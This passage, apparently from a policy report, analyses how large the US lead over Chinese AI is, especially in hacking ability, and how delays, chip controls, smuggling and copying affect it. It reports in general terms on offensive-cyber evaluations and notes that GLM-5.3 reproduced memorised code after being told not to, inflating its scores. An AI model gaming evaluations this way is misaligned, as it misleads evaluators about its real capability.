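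That insurance is weaker against hacking. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Chips in a data centre also give little protection to a water company that hasn't installed any of these defenders.

### What a later release does to the lead

Parrack's figures concern slower research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this with building at full speed but waiting longer to release new models. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 if their developers couldn't follow American work.

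The article compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They copy the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. Some of these benefits depend on American products being on sale, so if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it.

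ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. Longer waits before release would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. The conclusion depends on Chinese developers learning a lot from released models and American developers keeping unreleased ones secure.

A long wait would also make the American lead look smaller for a while. If Chinese models are seven months behind and American companies start releasing theirs six months later than they do now, the best Chinese model will at first be only about a month behind the best American one on sale. This could be politically difficult, because customers and politicians may think China has nearly caught up, even though the unreleased American models are as far ahead as before.

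Amodei's argument for a larger lead therefore applies mainly to pacing, which becomes riskier as the lead shrinks. If ChinaTalk is right, a developer can hold back a hacking model for a few months without waiting for the United States to get further ahead. Delaying the release may also help maintain the lead.

### How large a lead is enough?

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian argued that unless Americans address their anxiety about losing a race to China, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Tests over the past year have consistently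 put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or might win.

She thinks this happens because people move on to some other Chinese advantage whenever the tests look reassuring, such as talent, electricity, data or China's success at putting AI to use. Qian argues that most of these matter little for frontier models, at least over the period when the United States might slow down. For instance, 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.

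Amodei's wording is open to this criticism, because "as large as possible" sets no size at which the lead is big enough to use. His actions partly answer it. Anthropic has already delayed its next training run, and he wants Congress to act now, with the lead at six to twelve months, so he isn't waiting for a bigger lead before starting to slow down. But without a figure, a government that dislikes pacing can always ask for a few more months of lead first.

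The United States could answer Qian by choosing a threshold in advance. For example, it might allow slower research as long as Chinese models stayed at least six months behind on agreed tests and American companies kept several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Lambert's doubts about measurement would still apply, and officials could move the threshold when it became inconvenient, though they would at least have to do so openly.

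In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country with a lead in AI would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and schools. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei merely asserts that a Chinese lead would bring military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, which a higher test score doesn't provide.

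McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, consider the ability to use AI at scale far more important than having the most powerful model. Anthropic's May paper partly accepts this, since it treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the competition, but it ranks model intelligence first.

Bauschard's criticism is weakest for hacking, as his own example shows. He imagines a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems can't detect or counter, and he calls this a serious strategic advantage. Such a system needs no factories or minerals beyond the data centre it runs on. Once a state has a model that finds zero-days, it can use it almost immediately. Being first can therefore matter a great deal in cyber operations, even if it matters much less for drones. For release decisions, the useful measure is the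 gap between the two countries' models on cyber tasks, which a general index can miss.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself, because he fears that AI will escape human control when he writes about safety but assumes that the Chinese government will control it when he writes about China. The two fears are compatible if they concern different models or different times. A government could control one model well enough to attack a power grid with it, then lose control of its successor. Still, the more likely developers are to lose control of advanced AI, the less either country gains by building it first.

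### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express describes this as an unresolved tension and explains the danger using a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Depending on these conditions, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

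The newspaper's essay places Amodei's proposal in that last situation. In the model, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it great harm, and reducing its supply of chips doesn't create that belief. Talk of a decisive victory gives both players less reason to agree to stop, because it makes the prize seem larger. If this is right, chip controls can give the United States time but can't end the race. Amodei mostly claims that they give time, since he describes the lead as "breathing room", but his agreement with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese victory also makes the prize seem larger.

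Chinese leaders may see a large American lead as a threat to their security. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. He compares a commanding lead to "a closing window" for China. Nobody can test this forecast of a crisis in advance. If it is right, a lead of 24 months might not be safer than one of 12, although Anthropic's paper treats the longer lead as better.

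The first Chinese responses to Amodei's September essay were hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping. That attribution needs better confirmation, because it would be unusual for a head of state to say this about a businessman's essay.

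Amodei does say he wants to hold back Chinese AI, as the newspaper claims. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that such language could make Western voters less willing to cooperate with China. He would prefer to emphasise what both countries stand to lose. But hostility hasn't prevented all cooperation. Within weeks of the essay, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, even though the American chip controls remained in place.

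The race within the United States may be harder to slow. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence while setting safety standards that he considers far too low. There is some evidence for both effects so far. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but that promise did not require any company to slow down. A competitor would give up much more by slowing down, and Google was still releasing new frontier models in November.

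## How far ahead the leading models are, and whether the gap lasts

How long a delay protects people and how much a developer can safely slow down both depend on how soon somebody else builds a model that hacks equally well. Sacks has put the American lead at six to nine months, and Amodei has said it is rarely more than six to twelve, but neither was talking about hacking in particular. Government testers and research groups have measured hacking ability, mostly by comparing closed American models with open-weight ones, which are the most worrying because nobody can withdraw them.

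Testers usually measure the gap by taking a new open-weight model, finding an older closed model with about the same score, and counting the months between the two release dates. This shows how long earlier closed models stayed ahead. Today's best models may stay ahead for a longer or shorter time.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested the two open-weight models it thought most likely to be the best at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It gave them the 70 of its 96 narrow tasks that it could compare with older results. Eighteen were at the level of a technical non-expert, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

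At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models were further behind on simulated networks. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

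AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it can't exploit the next weakness or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a human operator or better software around the model could help with planning, but would do less for a model that lacks the skill to break into the next machine.

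AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, although both estimates are based on only a few models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could make about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs would help only if the model sometimes succeeds rather than always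 getting stuck at the same step.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. When it repeated the narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, the closest matches among the closed models did not change. Safeguards made little difference to the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a finished program works, but it complied after a few more tries.

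The American assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, used different tests and also rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Because two government bodies agree, four months is a fairly solid estimate of this model's lag on separate, well-defined hacking tasks.

### Did an open model match Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those advances. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November.

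That was a demanding test, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the existing trend. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compiled the public evidence for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to a summary of his analysis on jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At their old pace, open-weight developers would have needed those seven months on top of their usual lag of four to seven months. They would have matched Mythos Preview no earlier than March 2027, or November 2026 if it was only three months ahead of the trend.

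Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came first, on 16 July, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published its weights. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but not as good as Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, five steps short of the first version of Mythos Preview, and completed the attack less often. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. Kimi K3 kept track of an attack's progress and recovered better from failed approaches, but its searches for flaws did not lead to any confirmed damage.

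Kimi K3 was weakest at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. For each, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. The most serious result is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In a test by UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

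Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months and a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The table shows how quickly open-weight models improved on ExploitBench. The scores include partial credit.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
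|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, restricted | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June, restricted | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai's comparison |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The two scores from Z.ai come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.2, for example, got 24% rather than 21.4% in the test with Kimi K3. Developers also have a reason to report high scores, but Z.ai's claim of a large improvement has some independent support. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超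 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The most direct comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the V8 vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

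Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned for tighter controls on Chinese AI, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the result doesn't make Anthropic look good, since it shows that a model anyone can download nearly matched one the company was still withholding.

GLM-5.3 also did well in more realistic trials. Anthropic's researchers used it to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model worked for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. In a separate test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used patches that users had not yet received to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, without human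 help and at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests, completing three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar though not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in a separate test of how well the model finds flaws. A model that remembers old flaws can still help an attacker, but its test scores would overstate how well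 it finds new ones.

GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits within five months of Anthropic's announcement. That is near the short end of the predicted range and much sooner than the old trend implied. The evidence that it matched Mythos Preview at attacking whole networks is much weaker. To match it fully, GLM-5.3 would need results like those of the later version of Mythos Preview, which also took control of a simulated industrial plant in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

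Anthropic forecast a gap of six to eighteen months in April, and of six to twelve months in June. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than either forecast, though the June one was about many developers, not just one. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in July of Mythos Preview's ability to produce exploits, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." He may well have been right at the time, since GLM-5.3 came out the following month.

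Newer Chinese models are of little use for this test. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 were released with reduced hacking functions. A low score for either model may therefore understate what its developer can build.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other groups have put the gap at anything from three to eight months. The table lists the main estimates from 2026.

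| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, spring | Open models, hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI (2026), May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
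| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI and Epoch AI seem to disagree about how far GLM-5.3 trails the leading models, but the date from which each gap is counted may explain much of the difference. The Straits Times reports that CAISI, a group of testers at the US standards agency, estimates the gap at around four months. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, which would point to January or February if also counted from August. But on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that "today's best" open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from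 that date gives late March or April, which agrees with CAISI's estimate.

The gap in hacking ability can also change differently from the gap in general ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on its general index, which combines many tests. By May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) had raised the estimate to four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell over roughly the same period. One company can cause such a difference by putting more effort into coding and security than into science or languages.

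A gap in months is also a poor measure of how different two models are. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took around eight months to get from one to the other. Both figures can be right because the best score rises in jumps, so a model can match one that is four months old and still be far behind the newest.

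The choice of test matters even more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was 14 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on a widely used public programming test and 38 points behind on a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. Public tests can make the gap look too small because developers can prepare a model for them, and the questions may be in its training data.

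On some hacking tasks there is hardly any gap. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that includes finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes results that the security company A Security published on 23 November, from a test on websites in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Security built the websites for the test, so no model could have memorised them. However, the test included no Anthropic models, and the best OpenAI model the magazine mentions is GPT-5.6 Sol.

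These results suggest that the gap is smallest for finding ordinary flaws, larger for turning a flaw into a working exploit, and largest for attacking a whole network. The relevant gap therefore appears close to zero if the concern is that criminals will soon find more flaws, and seven months or more if the concern is fully automated break-ins.

The software around a model complicates the comparison further. The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published an index of how dangerous various models are in attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testers understate the risk when they look at models alone, because it also depends on the models' tools and how independently they can act. It also says that other countries' models are closing the gap quickly. Booz Allen works for the American government and uses the index to argue that the United States should build both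 offensive and defensive AI faster, so its findings need confirmation from testers with less to gain. Smaller tests by Semgrep support the point about software, since changing it made more difference than changing the model, though Semgrep also has something to gain because it sells security products.

### Open models, Chinese models and unreleased models

Most of these estimates measure how far open-weight models trail the leading models, but politicians usually quote them as if they measured how far China trails. The two gaps have been similar because Chinese companies have published the weights of most of their best models. But Meta, an American company, also publishes weights, and Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without them. If more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, the open-weight gap will overstate how far China is behind. It will still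 be the right figure for estimating the capabilities of models that criminals can run without supervision.

CAISI also compares the two countries directly by combining results from several tests into one score, in which hard tasks count for more. According to The Decoder, both countries' best hacking scores have risen since early 2025, and China's have been lower throughout. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

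Release dates can also misstate the gap because developers have their models before they release them. Some organisations were using Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and the company had presumably finished training it earlier still. Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The gap between release dates matches the real gap only if both sides wait equally long. If American companies wait longer, their real lead is larger than the gap between release dates. Tech Jacks Solutions makes the same point about Epoch AI's estimate.

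Restricted release makes it hard to choose the date from which to measure the gap. GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August, 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but only 2.6 months after the public could first use Fable 5, a model of the same class with its hacking ability blocked. The two figures differ only because of the starting date, so the shorter one partly reflects Anthropic's caution in releasing its models, as well as any progress China has made in catching up.

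### What six weeks would cost

Anthropic's delay to its next training run lasts six weeks, or about 1.4 months. If every American developer stopped all progress for that long while Chinese developers continued as before, an American lead of four months would shrink by 35%, to 2.6 months, and a lead of seven months would shrink by 20%, to 5.6 months.

The same loss of lead time also narrows the gap in ability. If both countries follow AISI's February trend, in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the rival's. Cutting that lead to 2.6 months would lower the ratio to about 1.5. For a seven-month lead, the same loss would lower it from about 2.8 to 2.3. These ratios are only illustrative, because the best models have beaten the trend since April.

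This example exaggerates the setback from Anthropic's delay. The company has postponed pretraining for one model, and its researchers can still improve existing models. OpenAI and Google have not stopped, so the US lead shrinks only if Anthropic would otherwise have had the best model. Anthropic itself may lose up to six weeks to its American competitors.

Postponing only the public release shrinks the measured gap without changing the real lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and a Chinese company finishes an equal one on 1 May. If each company releases its model as soon as it is finished, the measured gap is four months. If the American company instead waits until 12 February, the measured gap is about 2.6 months, the same as if American research had stopped for six weeks. But the American company still had the ability four months before the Chinese company did.

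ChinaTalk argues that the lead could even grow. If the Chinese company needed to study the released American model, it might not finish its own until mid-June. The measured gap would then be four months again, while the real gap would be about 5.4 months.

### What lasts and what does not

Keeping the lead could mean that the United States stays in front, that the gap stays the same size, or that nobody else gets a particular ability. The evidence supports a different conclusion about each.

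American companies have stayed in front, although which one leads keeps changing. Mythos Preview led in hacking in April. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken even Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In AISI's December results, the two models that completed the harder Zero Energy network were both OpenAI's. The lead in general ability has changed in a similar way. On 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model since February. Less than three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon. A company that delays a release for a few months can expect to lose first place, at least for a while, but probably to another American company.

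The size of the gap is less certain. Since early 2026, most estimates of the gap in hacking ability have been between four and seven months, down from AISI's six to ten in 2025. This could be the start of a trend, or it could reflect one company's success, since Z.ai made both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A single strong release can shorten the measured gap by several months, and the gap widens again when an American company makes the next advance.

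Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in what they can do can grow. The Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If that ratio stays the same, the difference is half an hour when the best models can do one-hour tasks, and half a working week when they can do week-long tasks.

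No developer has been the only one with a particular hacking ability for long. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. Closed models have since begun to pass it, and in October an open-weight model completed three of Irregular's thirteen multi-stage attacks.

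The decision to delay a release depends most on how long an ability stays exclusive. By withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic could keep criminals from using the model's skill at building exploits until about the end of August, unless they got past GPT-5.5's safeguards first. Since then they have been able to download a model about as good at this, so withholding Mythos Preview for that reason alone achieves little. Withholding a stronger model can still help. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks. If the gap of four to seven months holds for Astra too, an open-weight model of similar ability will appear between January and April 2027, provided its developer is willing to publish it.

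## How a lead is lost: chips, copied outputs and stolen weights

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A rival can close a gap like that by doing its own research, getting more chips, training on the outputs of American models, or stealing a model's weights. Delaying general release does a lot to prevent the copying of outputs but very little to prevent the other three.

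### Independent progress

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year for leaders and followers alike, because researchers find better methods and chips improve. Suppose a leading company has ten times its rival's compute, and that better methods and new chips together let each company do ten times as much every year. After one year the rival can train the model that the leader can train today. By then the leader can train a model that needs ten times as much compute, so the rival is still a year behind. Falling costs therefore let more companies train models with older abilities, but don't help any of them catch up with the leader.

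Old hacking abilities are still dangerous when they spread, because a criminal gang only needs a model that can get past its victims' defences, not the best model in the world. Even if American companies always stayed a year ahead, each hacking ability they developed would eventually become cheap enough for others to build.

To catch up, a follower has to gain more from new ideas than the leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with little compute can do this. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies short of compute have more reason to try risky methods that might use less of it, and some of these methods have worked. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, the first model trained to reason at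 length before answering, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is largely a guess.

But testing a new method takes compute, and the richest companies can also pay for the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as quickly as those with less.

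Followers can also repeat what a leader has done. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Once people know something is possible, they put more effort into doing it. Still, Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A new training run may take three months, and the leader moves on in that time. Leaders also read their followers' papers. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy methods that work.

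In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan warned against attributing all of China's progress to copying. American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers that Chinese developers publish, and up to half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese. Some of them work for American companies, so the figure is better evidence of Chinese talent than of Chinese companies' abilities.

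Methods are hard to keep secret. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in a report on protecting AI research that a company can keep a model's weights in one guarded place, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. An employee who changes jobs takes some of those methods along.

Postponing general release makes little difference to any of this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, it described in some detail what the model could do, so its competitors learned that the ability was achievable. Anthropic could have kept the model secret, but then software makers outside its small group of partners would have had no warning.

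### Chips

American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, along with what China would need to make its own. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory, which American rules have kept from China since December 2024. China can't make enough of it, and 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. For the rest it relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

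The estimate Anthropic cited, that Huawei's output in 2026 would equal 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, is based on the two companies' product plans. The same analysis projects only 2% in 2027. These percentages should be treated with some caution, because companies often miss their plans and Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls. But Chinese AI executives, who have less reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, also complain that they are short of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

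China therefore depends on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects the country to get about two thirds of its AI computing power from them by the end of 2027, by buying them legally, smuggling them and renting them.

#### Legal sales

The United States has loosened some of its controls on chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licences for certain chips. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to American customers. Buyers must also check that nobody uses the chips remotely without permission.

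The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese customers, and the US government approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. More than 30% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

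Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the records still list several large orders as "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect Chinese chipmakers. The approvals therefore show more about what Washington was willing to sell than about what Chinese developers received. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits and used them for AI.

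#### Smuggling

Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The charges are not proof, but the sum suggests that prosecutors believe smuggling happens on an industrial scale. Another network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

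Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Enforcement can reduce the traffic. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so China's total server imports probably fell by less.

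#### Renting abroad

Renting chips is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, and for most of 2026 it was largely legal. American rules covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

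On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it gives a company that is headquartered in China, or has a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

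The new limit is low enough to catch serious training projects. In 2025, for example, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Nobody can yet measure the effect on Chinese developers, which will depend on whether data centres find out who really owns their customers.

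In the same rule, the department repealed Biden-era regulations that it had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models. In June, however, the department had stopped foreigners from even using Fable 5, so its policy on exporting models is hard to understand.

Chip controls make it more useful for an American developer to delay releasing a model, because a Chinese rival with less compute takes longer to build an equal one. The delay itself doesn't change how many chips rivals have. Limiting those chips is one of the few ways Washington can make delays protect people for longer.

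### Copied outputs

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over developers who copy a competitor's model without permission, usually using fake accounts.

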